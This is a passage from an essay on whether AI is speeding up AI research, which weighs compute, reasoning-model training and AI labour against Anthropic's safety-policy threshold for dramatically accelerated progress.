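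Tadepalli argues that the figure of 80 per cent leaves out research compute. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, while doubling both labour and research compute makes it twice as fast. Allowing for research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. But if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth having, one could reasonably credit AI with the compute's contribution too.

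In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but doubled in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. METR thinks AI probably contributed less than other factors to the speedup in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, one improvement in technique explains most of what METR measured.

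The choice between these explanations affects whether Anthropic has crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Applying it therefore means separating the effects of these inputs, which Tadepalli and METR do differently for the same company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

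Compute and technique will become harder to separate as AI does more of the research, because a laboratory can then use extra compute to run more copies of the AI that develops new techniques. With a fixed human staff, ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the progress in Greenblatt's equation. If AI does all the work and the laboratory can run ten times as many copies of it, labour and research compute both rise tenfold, and so does progress.

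A laboratory that had failed to build human-level AI with 10^41 operations could not count on this, since it would have no human-level researchers to copy. It could run weaker ones in almost unlimited numbers, but if they mistook random variation for progress, they would mostly produce false reports. If a model could make even small improvements to its own training and check them reliably, though, the laboratory could run the improved version and repeat the process, and a shortage of technique might not last long.
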